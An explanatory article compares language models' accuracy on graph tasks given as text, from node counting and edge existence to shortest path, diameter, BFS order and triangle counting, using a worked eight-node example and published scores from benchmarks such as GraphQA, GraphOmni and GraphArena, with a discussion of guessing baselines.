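# Why language models answer counting and existence questions about graphs better than shortest-path and diameter questions

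## What do these graph questions ask of a language model?

A graph is a set of points (nodes) and the links (edges) that join pairs of them. Road maps and friendship networks both have this form. Since 2023, researchers have tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by describing a small graph in text and asking questions about it. The models usually do well when asked how many nodes there are or whether an edge joins two given nodes. They do worse at finding a shortest path between two nodes, and often worse still at finding the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two nodes. However, early models failed even at counting nodes, and counting triangles is often harder than finding the diameter. Most published scores are for models from 2023 to 2025, not the strongest models of late 2026.

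An ordinary computer program answers all of these instantly, but the questions differ in how much a solver has to work out, and in what order, before answering. A small graph can illustrate the difference.

### Eight nodes and nine edges

```
    B           F
   / \         / \
  A   D ----- E---G --- H
   \ /
    C
```

The nodes are A to H. The edges are A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D, D–E, E–F, E–G, F–G and G–H. The edges have no direction, so A–B and B–A are the same edge. They also have no weight, so each counts as one step.

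| Task | Question | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Node count | How many nodes are there? | 8 |
| Edge count | How many edges are there? | 9 |
| Edge existence | Does an edge join C and D? | Yes |
| Node degree | How many edges meet at D? | 3 |
| Connected nodes | Which nodes share an edge with E? | D, F, G |
| Connectivity | Does any path join A and H? | Yes |
| Cycle check | Does any route return to its start without reusing an edge? | Yes, A–B–D–C–A for one |
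| Triangle counting | How many sets of three nodes have all three edges? | 1 (E, F, G) |
| Shortest path | What is the shortest path from B to F? | B–D–E–F, distance 3 |
| BFS order | In what order does breadth-first search from A visit the nodes? | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| Diameter | What is the largest distance between any two nodes? | 5 |

Edge existence takes one look: either C–D is on the list or it isn't. Connectivity sounds like the same question and is quite different. No edge joins A and H, so a solver has to follow edges from A through D, E and G before it can say yes. (The everyday word "connected" blurs this. In the task that researchers call "connected nodes", it means sharing an edge.)

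The diameter depends on the distance between every pair of nodes. Eight nodes make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and only one of them, A and H, is 5 edges apart. Four more pairs are 4 edges apart, so a solver that gets 27 distances right but overlooks A and H will answer 4 instead of 5.

The diameter is the length of the longest of the *shortest* paths between pairs of nodes, which is 5 in this graph. It is easy to confuse with the length of the longest path that repeats no node. The path C–A–B–D–E–F–G–H visits all eight nodes once and has 7 edges, the most such a path can have in a graph of this size, but the shortest route between C and H has only 4. In *GraphOmni*, a large collection of graph tests, Xu, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that some models confused the two lengths. The question also needs a connected graph, because otherwise some pairs of nodes have no path between them, and mathematicians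 call the diameter infinite or leave it undefined.

### Breadth-first search

The standard way to find distances is breadth-first search (BFS), an algorithm that visits nodes in order of their distance from a start node. It keeps a queue of nodes that it has found and not yet examined. At each step it takes the node at the front, looks at that node's neighbours, and adds any new ones to the back, recording for each a distance one greater than that of the node it came from. Starting from A, at distance 0:

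| Node taken from the queue | New nodes found | Their distance from A | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 1 | B, C |
| B | D | 2 | C, D |
| C | none | – | D |
| D | E | 3 | E |
| E | F, G | 4 | F, G |
| F | none | – | G |
| G | H | 5 | H |
| H | none | – | empty |

The third row shows why the search must record which nodes it has found. C has an edge to D, but the search has already found D through B, and without a record of this it would put D in the queue twice. To produce a path, the search also records which node led to which. It reached H from G, G from E, E from D, D from B and B from A, so A–B–D–E–G–H is a shortest path from A to H.

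The question about B and F needs only one search from B, which can stop on reaching F. A search from A gives all the distances from A, but not the distance from B to H. The simple method for finding the diameter is therefore to run BFS from every node, record the largest distance each time, and take the largest of those.

| Start node | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
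| Farthest node | H | H | H | H | A | A | A | A |
| Its distance | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The largest number in the bottom row is 5, which is the diameter.

### The graph as text

A language model takes in text, so someone has to turn the graph into text first. Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2024), in *Talk like a Graph*, put this as a formula: A = f(g(G), Q). Here G is the graph, g is the rule that turns it into text, Q is the question, f is the model and A is the answer. The result of applying g is a serialization of the graph, and the same graph has many. The plainest is an edge list:

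```
(A, B) (A, C) (B, D) (C, D) (D, E) (E, F) (E, G) (F, G) (G, H)
```

An adjacency list gives each node a line with all its neighbours, so every edge appears twice:

```
A: B, C
B: A, D
C: A, D
D: B, C, E
E: D, F, G
F: E, G
G: E, F, H
H: G
```

An adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two and a 0 where none does:

```
  A B C D E F G H
A 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0
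B 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
C 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
D 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0
E 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0
F 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0
G 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
H 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0
```

All three formats contain the same information but arrange it differently. The adjacency list puts D's neighbours together, while the edge list spreads them over three entries. In the matrix, checking for the edge C–D means finding the fourth digit of the third row, and Xu and colleagues print their matrices without row or column letters. Models' scores change with the format used.

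Fatemi and colleagues use format names that can be misleading. Their "adjacency" encoding is an edge list, and their "incident" encoding is an adjacency list written in sentences such as "Node 0 is connected to nodes 1, 2." They also describe graphs as stories, in which James and Robert are friends and a question about an edge becomes a question about a friendship.

A complete prompt for the example, in a plain style, might run:

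> The nodes of an undirected graph are A, B, C, D, E, F, G and H. Its edges are (A, B), (A, C), (B, D), (C, D), (D, E), (E, F), (E, G), (F, G) and (G, H). What is the diameter of this graph?

The first sentence of this prompt helps with the easy questions because it reduces counting the nodes to counting a list of eight letters. Without it, a solver would have to pick the distinct letters out of the edges, and would miss any node that has no edge. Fatemi and colleagues include such a list in all nine of their encodings. Seven use names or letters for the nodes. The "adjacency" and "incident" encodings number them from 0, so a graph whose last node is 8 has nine nodes.

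### From prompt to answer

A model first splits its text into tokens, short pieces such as a word, a number or a bracket. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer has an attention step that lets each position in the text draw information from the positions before it. When the prompt ends by asking about C and D, the final position can draw information from the place in the edge list where C and D appear together.

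The model produces one token per forward pass, which is one run through its stack of layers. The number of layers is fixed when engineers design the model, so it is the same for a graph of eight nodes as for a graph of eighty. If the model must answer the diameter question with only a number, it has to compute the "5" from the edges in a single pass, without writing down the queue or the distances along the way.

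A model can store intermediate results in a chain of thought, the series of steps it writes before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the text for the next forward pass, so the model can write out the rows of the BFS table one after another and refer back to them. It also gets another pass for every token. Some models do this only when prompted, for example with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" or a few solved examples placed before the question. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to do it, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, and their chains can be very long.

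One of the solved examples that Xu and colleagues put into their prompts works through BFS on a graph of nine nodes. The search takes node 7 from the queue, adds its neighbour 4, takes 4, adds 0, and so on. The final order is correct, even though the written steps skip node 6 and leave out one of node 2's neighbours. In a longer search, an omitted neighbour can change every distance that depends on it.

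### Where the tests came from

The first large test of this kind was NLGraph, which Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, released in May 2023. People were already using language models for jobs with a graph hidden inside them, such as planning a robot's actions or answering a question by linking several facts. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the models could handle a graph when it was stated openly. They wrote 29,370 problems on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes, covering eight tasks. Three were connectivity, cycle check and shortest path. The other five were more demanding:

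- topological sort: put the nodes of a directed graph in an order in which every edge points forward
- maximum flow: find how much can pass from one node to another when each edge has a limited capacity
- bipartite matching: in a graph whose nodes form two groups, with edges only between the groups, choose as many edges as possible that share no node
- Hamilton path: find a path that visits every node exactly once
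- simulating a graph neural network: repeatedly replace each node's numbers with the sum of its neighbours' numbers

Their shortest-path task differs from the one in the table above because its edges have weights, and the shortest path is the one with the smallest total weight. In one problem, the route from node 3 to node 1 through node 2 has two edges and a total weight of 6. A route through node 0 has three edges but a total weight of 5, so it is the right answer. A model has to add as well as search, so a score on this task doesn't carry over directly to unweighted graphs.

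Fatemi and colleagues at Google Research released GraphQA later in 2023. It includes more elementary questions about node count, edge count, node degree, edge existence and connected nodes, as well as connectivity (which it calls "reachability"), triangle counting and shortest-path length. Its graphs have 5 to 20 nodes. Neither set includes the diameter. Xu and colleagues include it, on graphs of 5 to 30 nodes, but leave out node count and edge existence. Comparing the simplest questions with the hardest therefore often means combining results from different tests, with different graphs and different models.

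Researchers like graph problems partly because a program can generate as many as they need. Wang and colleagues choose a number of nodes n and a probability p, then connect each pair of nodes with probability p. With n = 8 and p = 1/3, a graph has a little over nine edges on average, about as many as the example. There are 2²⁸ possible graphs on eight labelled nodes, more than 268 million, so any given one is unlikely to have been in a model's training data. Researchers can also make the problems harder by raising n.

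A program can also mark the answers. If the answer is a number, the program compares it with the correct one. If the answer is a path or a visiting order, the program checks it against the rules, because more than one answer may be right. The example graph has two shortest paths from A to H and four valid BFS orders from A.

In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) give much the same reasons for building a newer test, which uses graphs of 8 to 160 nodes extracted from real networks. They add that describing a graph takes a long input, and that a model can't copy the answer from the text. They also note that OpenAI used a graph test, GraphWalks, to measure how GPT-5 handles long inputs.

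All this applies to answers that a model works out in text. A model that can write and run code can instead call a library such as NetworkX, which has a function for the diameter. According to *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models with access to such libraries can often solve the classical graph tasks almost perfectly.

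## How large are the differences in accuracy between tasks?

On a single test, a model can score 100% on counting nodes and less than 15% on counting triangles. Scores for shortest path and diameter usually fall in between, and the gap between them depends on the model and the size of the graphs. In 2023, models couldn't reliably do even the easy tasks.

### From the first scores to GPT-4o-mini

Fatemi and colleagues ran their main GraphQA tests on a version of Google's 2022 model PaLM with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) reprinted the scores in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* to compare them with those of small models they had trained on the same tasks. The graphs in the test set averaged about 12 nodes and 40 edges.

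In *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the same benchmark to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, which had to answer in text without running code. The table compares the two sets of results as percentages of correct answers. A zero-shot prompt contains only the graph and the question, while the chain-of-thought prompts here also include worked examples.

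| Task | 2023, zero-shot | 2023, chain of thought | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | 21.7 | 27.6 | 100.0 |
| Edge count | 12.4 | 12.8 | 45.6 |
| Edge existence | 44.5 | 42.8 | 87.0 |
| Node degree | 14.0 | 29.2 | 54.6 |
| Connectivity | 84.9 | 45.2 | – |
| Cycle check | 76.0 | 58.0 | 92.6 |
| Shortest path (length only) | 11.5 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Triangle counting | 1.5 | 8.1 | 14.4 |

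In the 2023 results, the model did poorly even at counting and lookup. It got the number of nodes wrong almost four times in five, although the prompt listed the nodes, and it did worse than random guessing on edge existence. Its two high zero-shot scores were on connectivity and cycle check, both yes-or-no questions, where always giving the more common answer can score well. With worked examples in the prompt, it did better at shortest path (38.6%) than at counting nodes (27.6%) or edges (12.8%), and its connectivity score fell by nearly half.

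GPT-4o-mini fits the usual description much better. It counted the nodes correctly every time and answered 87% of the edge-existence questions correctly, but found the length of a shortest path less than half the time. But it scored the same on counting edges as on shortest path. It also listed a node's neighbours correctly only 50.2% of the time, a surprisingly poor result for what is basically a lookup.

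### The same task on different tests

Hu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini on four other benchmarks. All four include a shortest-path task and two include a diameter task, so the results show how much a score on the same task depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Nodes | Shortest path (%) | Diameter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWiz | 2–100 | 8.5 | – |
| NLGraph | 5–35 | 35.9 | – |
| GraphQA | 5–20 | 45.6 | – |
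| GraphInstruct | 5–35 | 57.3 | 23.0 |
| GraphArena, small graphs | 4–19 (diameter 4–14) | 71.2 | 33.4 |
| GraphArena, large graphs | 20–50 (diameter 15–30) | 42.6 | 1.6 |

One model's accuracy on "shortest path" therefore ranges from 8.5% to 71.2%. Graph size accounts for some of this range, and NLGraph's edges have weights. Hu and colleagues complain that the field has no unified evaluation. For example, some tests require the path itself while others don't. Accuracy on simple tasks varies too. GPT-4o-mini got a node's degree right 54.6% of the time on GraphQA and 98.0% on GraphInstruct, a bigger difference than most of those between tasks.

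Comparisons between tasks are more reliable within one benchmark than across benchmarks. On GraphInstruct, a 2024 collection of 21 tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 90.7% on edge existence, 92.2% on connectivity, 57.3% on shortest path and 23.0% on diameter, which is the expected order.

*GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the same order but stricter marking. Its graphs come from real networks, and those for shortest path and diameter are from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. A node might be "France" and an edge might mean that a town is in France. Each prompt defines the task, works through one example and presents the problem. Each task has 500 small and 500 large graphs.

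The model has to write out a path as well as reach the right answer. In the shortest-path task, a program checks that the path exists and that no shorter one does. In the diameter task, the path must be a shortest path between its two ends, and no other pair of nodes may be farther apart. Tang and colleagues call an answer "hallucinatory" if it is in the right format but fails the basic requirement, for example because it uses an edge that isn't there. They call it "suboptimal" if it meets the basic requirement but isn't the best possible, for example because it gives a correct shortest path between two nodes when another pair is farther apart.

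GPT-4o, OpenAI's larger model at the time, gave hallucinatory answers to the diameter question 16% of the time on graphs of 5 nodes and more than 80% of the time on graphs of 30. So on the larger graphs, most of its answers weren't valid shortest paths, rather than valid ones that weren't the longest.

GraphArena's requirement to write out a route makes the diameter harder to guess, since the diameter of a small graph is usually a small number. Its diameter scores therefore aren't comparable with those from tests that need only the number. But GraphArena's shortest-path task also requires a route, so this requirement doesn't by itself explain why the diameter scores are so much lower.

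### Six tasks in GraphOmni

The most detailed comparison comes from Xu and colleagues, whose GraphOmni benchmark contains 241,726 queries. They varied four things besides the model:

- the task: connectivity, cycle check, shortest path, diameter, BFS order or triangle counting
- the kind of graph, from seven random generators, including ones that produce trees, graphs with a few highly connected hubs, and graphs whose nodes form two groups with edges only between them
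- the serialization, with seven formats
- the prompt, with nine schemes, from the bare question to a description of the algorithm accompanied by five solved examples

They also sorted the graphs into three groups of 5–10, 10–20 and 20–30 nodes. Graphs in the smallest group have about 12 edges on average, and those in the largest have about 78.

Each published score is an average over combinations of graph type, format and prompt, so it reflects a typical prompt, and a model can score much higher with a well-chosen one. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same task varied by up to 40 percentage points across formats and prompts. Describing the algorithm in the prompt tended to help with BFS order and diameter, but no combination was best for every model and task.

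The table shows five of the ten models in the main results. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers on graphs of 5–10 nodes, then on graphs of 20–30 nodes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) is the October 2024 version, and GPT-4o is the August 2024 version. o4-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, on only a quarter of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from Meta.

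| Task | o4-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 98.2 / 92.0 | 98.4 / 97.0 | 95.6 / 90.6 | 97.2 / 92.9 | 79.5 / 74.6 |
| Cycle check | 98.0 / 95.6 | 82.6 / 80.1 | 85.1 / 83.0 | 90.3 / 86.8 | 55.5 / 52.4 |
| Shortest path | 95.1 / 88.6 | 94.4 / 87.9 | 92.2 / 75.0 | 77.7 / 64.3 | 38.8 / 23.0 |
| Diameter | 98.9 / 34.6 | 83.7 / 56.7 | 64.0 / 45.6 | 77.6 / 39.8 | 41.3 / 18.6 |
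| BFS order | 95.5 / 32.5 | 91.4 / 26.8 | 81.5 / 21.6 | 65.9 / 29.5 | 18.7 / 0.6 |
| Triangle counting | 84.5 / 17.5 | 43.4 / 15.9 | 36.3 / 12.8 | 41.4 / 19.5 | 15.0 / 5.0 |

On graphs of 20–30 nodes, connectivity and cycle check are still fairly easy for the better models, and shortest path is not far behind for o4-mini and Claude. Diameter, BFS order and triangle counting are much harder. (Both yes-or-no tasks have high baselines, so Llama's 52.4% on cycle check is barely better than guessing.)

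On the largest graphs, all five models scored lower on BFS order than on diameter, even though BFS order takes one search and the diameter takes many. Xu and colleagues point to the form of the answer. For BFS order, the model must list every node that the search reaches, level by level, and one missing or misplaced node makes the whole list wrong. The diameter is a single number, which a model can get right even if it gets some of the distances wrong. On graphs of 5–10 nodes, where the list is short, Claude and GPT-4o did better on BFS order than on diameter.

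Xu and colleagues repeated the tests on graphs of 30–50 nodes, with about 3,000 questions. Accuracy on BFS order and triangle counting fell sharply, while accuracy on connectivity and cycle check held up. They also tested graphs from a film database and from molecules, where strong models scored close to 100% on connectivity and triangle counting was again the hardest of the six tasks. So the broad order of difficulty doesn't seem to be specific to the random graphs, although the exact scores certainly depend on them.

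### When shortest path and diameter come apart

Stronger models can score much higher on shortest path than on diameter, so the common practice of grouping the two as the "hard" tasks can be badly misleading. The grouping is reasonable for Llama 3.1 8B, whose two scores are within five points of each other at every graph size. This table, calculated from the scores that Xu and colleagues report, shows how many percentage points higher each model scored on shortest path than on diameter.

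| Model | 5–10 nodes | 10–20 nodes | 20–30 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | −4 | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 31 | 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 20 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 32 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3 | 2 | 4 |

On the smallest graphs, o4-mini was slightly better at finding the diameter than the shortest path. As the graphs grew, its shortest-path score fell from 95.1% to 88.6%, while its diameter score fell by 64 points. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed nearly the same pattern. For GPT-4o, however, the gap between the two scores was already 28 points on graphs of 5–10 nodes and hardly changed on larger ones.

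Llama's gap between shortest path and diameter is small because it seldom finds even one shortest path, which leaves little room to do worse on a question that depends on many of them. As models improve, accuracy on shortest path tends to rise first, and the gap widens. On small enough graphs, the gap closes again once the model can do both tasks, as with o4-mini.

o4-mini had the best diameter score on the two smaller graph sizes, but on graphs with 20–30 nodes Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22 points higher. Claude isn't a reasoning model and averaged fewer than 300 tokens per answer, while o4-mini averaged more than 1,600. The two models scored almost the same on shortest path, so an inability to find a path between two given nodes doesn't explain o4-mini's lower diameter score on the larger graphs.

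GraphArena gives similar results for other models. According to Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, scored as follows:

| Task | Small graphs | Large graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 98.8% | 94.2% |
| Diameter | 85.0% | 44.8% |

If anything, this comparison favours the diameter task. Tang and colleagues deliberately used smaller graphs for tasks that need more computation, so the large graphs have up to 50 nodes for shortest path but no more than 30 for diameter. On these large graphs, DeepSeek-V3 answered 94% of the shortest-path questions correctly but failed on more than half of the diameter questions.

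The gap also appears in small models. *G1* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several on GraphArena. Qwen2.5 7B, an Alibaba model without reasoning training, scored 70% on shortest path and 15% on diameter for small graphs, and 44% and 4% for large ones. The weaker Llama 3.2 3B scored 15% on shortest path and 16% on diameter for small graphs. A larger Llama model also showed no gap on GraphOmni, apparently for the same reason.

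Qwen2.5 7B's results were different on GraphOmni, where it scored 47% on shortest path and 45% on diameter for graphs of 5–10 nodes. The point at which accuracy on the two tasks diverges therefore depends on the test as well as the model. One likely cause is that GraphOmni, unlike GraphArena, accepts a number alone as the answer to a diameter question.

### All the questions on one benchmark

Guo and colleagues' benchmark includes both the easiest questions and diameter questions, unlike GraphQA and GraphOmni. It covers 50 tasks on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes, which they sampled from real networks and wrote as edge lists. They prompt the model to think step by step before answering.

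Here are the scores for three models that Guo and colleagues hadn't trained on these tasks. The third is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its larger model, R1.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Edge existence | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Edge count | 72% | 58% | 74% |
| Shortest path | 69% | 35% | 62% |
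| Diameter | 18% | 31% | 39% |

This is probably the clearest example of the pattern in any of the published results. Every model was nearly perfect on node count and edge existence, did worse on edge count, worse again on shortest path, and worst on diameter. (The paper labels the first column GPT-4o, but its averages match those that the paper gives elsewhere for GPT-4o-mini.)

GPT-4o-mini's scores seem to be based on very few questions. Its diameter score of 17.65% matches 3 right answers out of 17, and its shortest-path score of 69.23% matches 9 out of 13, or 18 out of 26. With so few questions, random variation could move either score by ten points or more. The small open models' scores are whole percentages, which fits the 100 test questions per task that the paper describes.

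Guo and colleagues also tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, and got the reverse result, with 94% on diameter and only 38% on shortest path. But they let the model use tools, and when a model can run code, the number of searches a task requires hardly matters. The low shortest-path score is still strange for a model with tools. The sample again seems to be tiny (38.46% is 5 out of 13), and the result is weak evidence of what o3-mini could work out in text.

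The benchmark's difficulty labels also don't always match how accurately models answer. Guo and colleagues grouped tasks partly by problem complexity, and put BFS order in the easy group with node count and edge existence. GPT-4o-mini answered BFS order correctly 52% of the time. The two 7B models each scored 12%, well below their scores on diameter, which is labelled hard.

### Nodes, edges and triangles

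"Counting" is too broad a category to be useful, because accuracy varies widely with what is being counted. On GraphQA graphs of the same size, GPT-4o-mini scored 100% on counting nodes, 45.6% on edges and 14.4% on triangles.

GraphQA's prompts list the nodes, but counting the edges means going through perhaps 40 pairs without missing one, and with an adjacency list the total also has to be halved. This is tedious but requires no search. Even so, GPT-4o-mini did no better at counting edges than at finding shortest paths on GraphQA, and only slightly better on the benchmark from Guo and colleagues.

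Triangles are another matter. The prompt doesn't list them, so the model has to find them before it can count them. The most direct method is to take every set of three nodes and check whether all three edges are there. With n nodes, the number of sets is

n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6.

A graph with 10 nodes has 120 sets of three nodes that could form a triangle. A graph with 30 nodes has 4,060, but only 435 pairs of nodes. Better methods than checking every set, such as taking each edge in turn and looking for neighbours shared by its two ends, still require a long series of checks and an exact running total.

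A small error is also more likely to make a triangle count wrong than a diameter. If a model misses one triangle, its total is wrong unless another mistake cancels out the error. If it gets one distance wrong while working out the diameter, its answer may well still be right, because only the largest distance counts. In GraphOmni, all ten models in the main table scored lower on triangle counting than on diameter at all three graph sizes. o4-mini scored highest on triangle counting, with 84.5% on graphs of 5–10 nodes, but its accuracy fell to 17.5% on graphs of 20–30 nodes.

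In the wrong answers that Xu and colleagues examined, some models missed an edge or assumed one that didn't exist. Others found the triangles but miscounted them. In some cases the model didn't look for triangles and guessed that there would be about one for every three nodes, which has no basis in graph theory.

Some tasks remain difficult even after training, at least for small models. Sanford and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter transformer on 100,000 GraphQA examples per task, and it reached 97.2% accuracy on shortest path but only 40.5% on triangle counting.

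Still, triangle counting doesn't always have the lowest accuracy. On the benchmark from Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 35% on triangles and 18% on diameter, though with so few questions the difference may be chance. GraphWiz provides firmer evidence that the order varies, with 400 questions per task on graphs of up to 100 nodes. Qwen2.5 7B answered 28.8% of its triangle questions correctly, but only 13.5% of its shortest-path questions. Triangle counting is often harder than diameter and usually harder than shortest path, but not always.

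### What is missing for newer models

GraphGym, the newest broad benchmark, doesn't show whether the gaps remain in the models of late 2026. It was introduced in August 2026 in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Its main results are averages over 202 tasks, many of which combine two or more simpler ones, and the OpenAI model it covers is again o4-mini. In text, o4-mini answered 83.5% of questions correctly on graphs of 10 nodes, 57.6% on 100 nodes and 34.4% on 1,000.

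Those averages show that graph size still mattered a lot, even for a reasoning model. They don't show whether a model lost points on shortest path, diameter or something else. For the strongest current models, a gap as large as o4-mini's 54 points on graphs of 20–30 nodes may have closed, or may now appear only on much larger graphs. Finding out would require testing the tasks separately again, preferably with node count, edge existence, shortest path and diameter all on the same graphs.

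## How much do guessing and the choice of graphs distort the scores?

A model that ignores the graph and always answers "yes" gets about two thirds of GraphOmni's connectivity questions right, but no such shortcut produces the order of a breadth-first search. Guessing therefore raises scores more on some tasks than on others, which explains part of the gap between yes-or-no and numerical questions. The choice of graphs also affects scores, because it determines path lengths and which answers are common. Both effects are large, but they don't fully explain why the stronger models do better on connectivity than on diameter.

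### Random guessing

Xu and colleagues give a baseline for each GraphOmni task, in percent:

| Task | 5–10 nodes | 10–20 nodes | 20–30 nodes | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 67.5 | 70.8 | 66.4 | Apparently, always answering "yes" |
| Cycle check | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | Guessing yes or no |
| Shortest path | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | Not explained |
| Diameter | 11.2 | 6.7 | 3.7 | A random number from 1 to the number of nodes |
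| Triangle counting | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | A random number from 1 to an estimated maximum |
| BFS order | 0 | 0 | 0 | Taken as zero, since there are so many possible orders |

Llama 3.1 8B's 74.6% on connectivity in the largest graphs looks respectable until one sees that always answering "yes" would score 66.4%.

The 50% chance baseline for shortest path can't be right, because the model has to write out a path. It looks like a figure for yes-or-no questions applied to the wrong task. If it were correct, Mistral 7B, a small open model, would be far worse than chance, since it scored 12.2% on the largest graphs. For NLGraph, Wang and colleagues used a more sensible baseline, a random choice among the valid paths between the two nodes, which scored 6% to 7% on their weighted graphs.

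The diameter questions may also include disconnected graphs. Xu and colleagues left out forests and two-group graphs because some would be disconnected, with infinite distances. But they kept ordinary random graphs, which can also be disconnected, and "scale-free" graphs, which they say can have several separate parts. Their note on exclusions gives no rule for disconnected graphs. If any were included, the right answer depends on a convention that the question doesn't mention.

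### The commonest answer

Guessing a diameter at random is a poor strategy, because some diameters are much more common than others. Take a random graph with 25 nodes in which each pair has an edge with probability 0.5. It has 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. Two nodes are more than two steps apart only if they have no edge between them and no neighbour in common. The first condition has probability 0.5. Any given third node is a neighbour of both with probability 1/4, so the probability that none of the other 23 nodes is a common neighbour is (3/4)²³, or about 0.0013. The expected number of pairs more than two steps apart is therefore

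300 × 0.5 × (3/4)²³ ≈ 0.2.

At most one graph in five can contain such a pair, so at least four in five have a diameter of 2. (A diameter of 1 would require all 300 edges.) Always answering 2 would score at least 80%, while guessing a random number from 1 to 25 would score 4%.

GraphOmni's graphs are more varied than this. Xu and colleagues choose the edge probability uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for one family of random graphs, and choose the number of edges in a similar way for another. The same calculation suggests that roughly half the 25-node graphs in these two families have a diameter of 2. The diameter task uses four families, including these two. If all four are equally common, always answering 2 would score about 25% on the largest graphs, even if that answer were never right for the other two families.

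This figure is an estimate based on how the graphs were generated, not a count of the correct answers. But it is far above the published baseline of 3.7%, and also above the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash (23.5%) and Llama 3.1 8B (18.6%).

Some published figures also suggest that the answers fall in a narrow range. Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 graphs of 30 nodes from each of two generators. The average distance between nodes was 1.76 edges in graphs with highly connected hubs and 2.07 in ordinary random graphs, so the diameter will usually be 2, 3 or 4.

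o4-mini's results on larger graphs may reflect this too. Its diameter score rose from 34.6% on 20–30 nodes to 37.9% on 30–50 and 40.4% on 50–100, although the task involves far more work on larger graphs. In the two random families, the share of graphs with a diameter of 2 also rises with size, to about two thirds at 75 nodes by the same calculation. But the error margins overlap, and the score of Qwen2.5 72B, a larger Alibaba model, fell from 29.6% to 8.9% between the smallest and largest of these sizes. So it is only a hint that o4-mini was guessing.

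Guessing can also score well on shortest-path questions that ask only for the length. The GraphQA test graphs average about 12 nodes and 40 edges, and 12 nodes form only 66 pairs. Probably about half the pairs share an edge, so always answering 1 might do about as well as GPT-4o-mini, which scored 45.6%.

### Path length and missing paths

Connectivity questions vary greatly in difficulty, and a single average hides this. Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, report that earlier work mostly used pairs of nodes one or two edges apart. They built a test that covers distances more evenly, with 50 pairs at each distance from 1 to 5 and 250 pairs with no path between them. In 50 of the unconnected pairs, one node had no edges, and in the other 200, the two nodes were in separate parts of the graph.

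The table gives the percentage of right answers on their hardest undirected graphs, written as edge lists. The models are now old.

| Pair of nodes | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 edges apart | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3–4 edges apart | 65 | 93 | 92 |
| 5 edges apart | 74 | 90 | 94 |
| No path, one node isolated | 100 | 92 | 84 |
| No path, separate parts | 18 | 34 | 20 |
| All pairs | 58 | 71 | 64 |

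All three models did worst by far on nodes in separate parts of the graph. A solver can answer "yes" after finding one path, but to answer "no" it has to follow every edge leading out from one node until nothing is left to explore. An isolated node is much easier, because the model only has to notice that it is missing from the edge list.

The models were also biased towards "yes". GPT-3 claimed a path for 82% of the pairs in separate parts of the graph, where no path exists, but for only 65% of the pairs three or four edges apart.

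The same model can therefore score very differently depending on the mix of questions. GPT-4 scored 71% on the full set, but it would have scored 97% if the test had contained only pairs one or two edges apart and pairs with an isolated node.

Dai and colleagues also checked the path the model gave. GPT-4's accuracy on connected pairs fell only from 100% to 90% as the distance grew. When answers counted as correct only if the path was also valid, its score fell from 86% for nodes one or two edges apart to 58% for nodes five edges apart. Many of its right answers at longer distances therefore came with a path that didn't exist.

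Models can use shortcuts even when a test has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Wang and colleagues balanced NLGraph's connectivity questions in this way, but accuracy dropped by more than 40% when they tested models on chains and cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other). They suspect that the models were relying on cues such as how often the prompt mentions a node. The end nodes of a chain are joined by a path but have only one edge each, so a model that relied on this cue would wrongly answer that they aren't connected.

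NLGraph's cycle questions may have a similar flaw. Wang and colleagues made the graphs with cycles by adding edges to cycle-free graphs, so a solver could do fairly well just by picking out the graphs with more edges. Without examples in the prompt, the GPT-3 model they tested didn't benefit from this shortcut. It scored exactly 50% at all three graph sizes, as it would by always giving the same answer.

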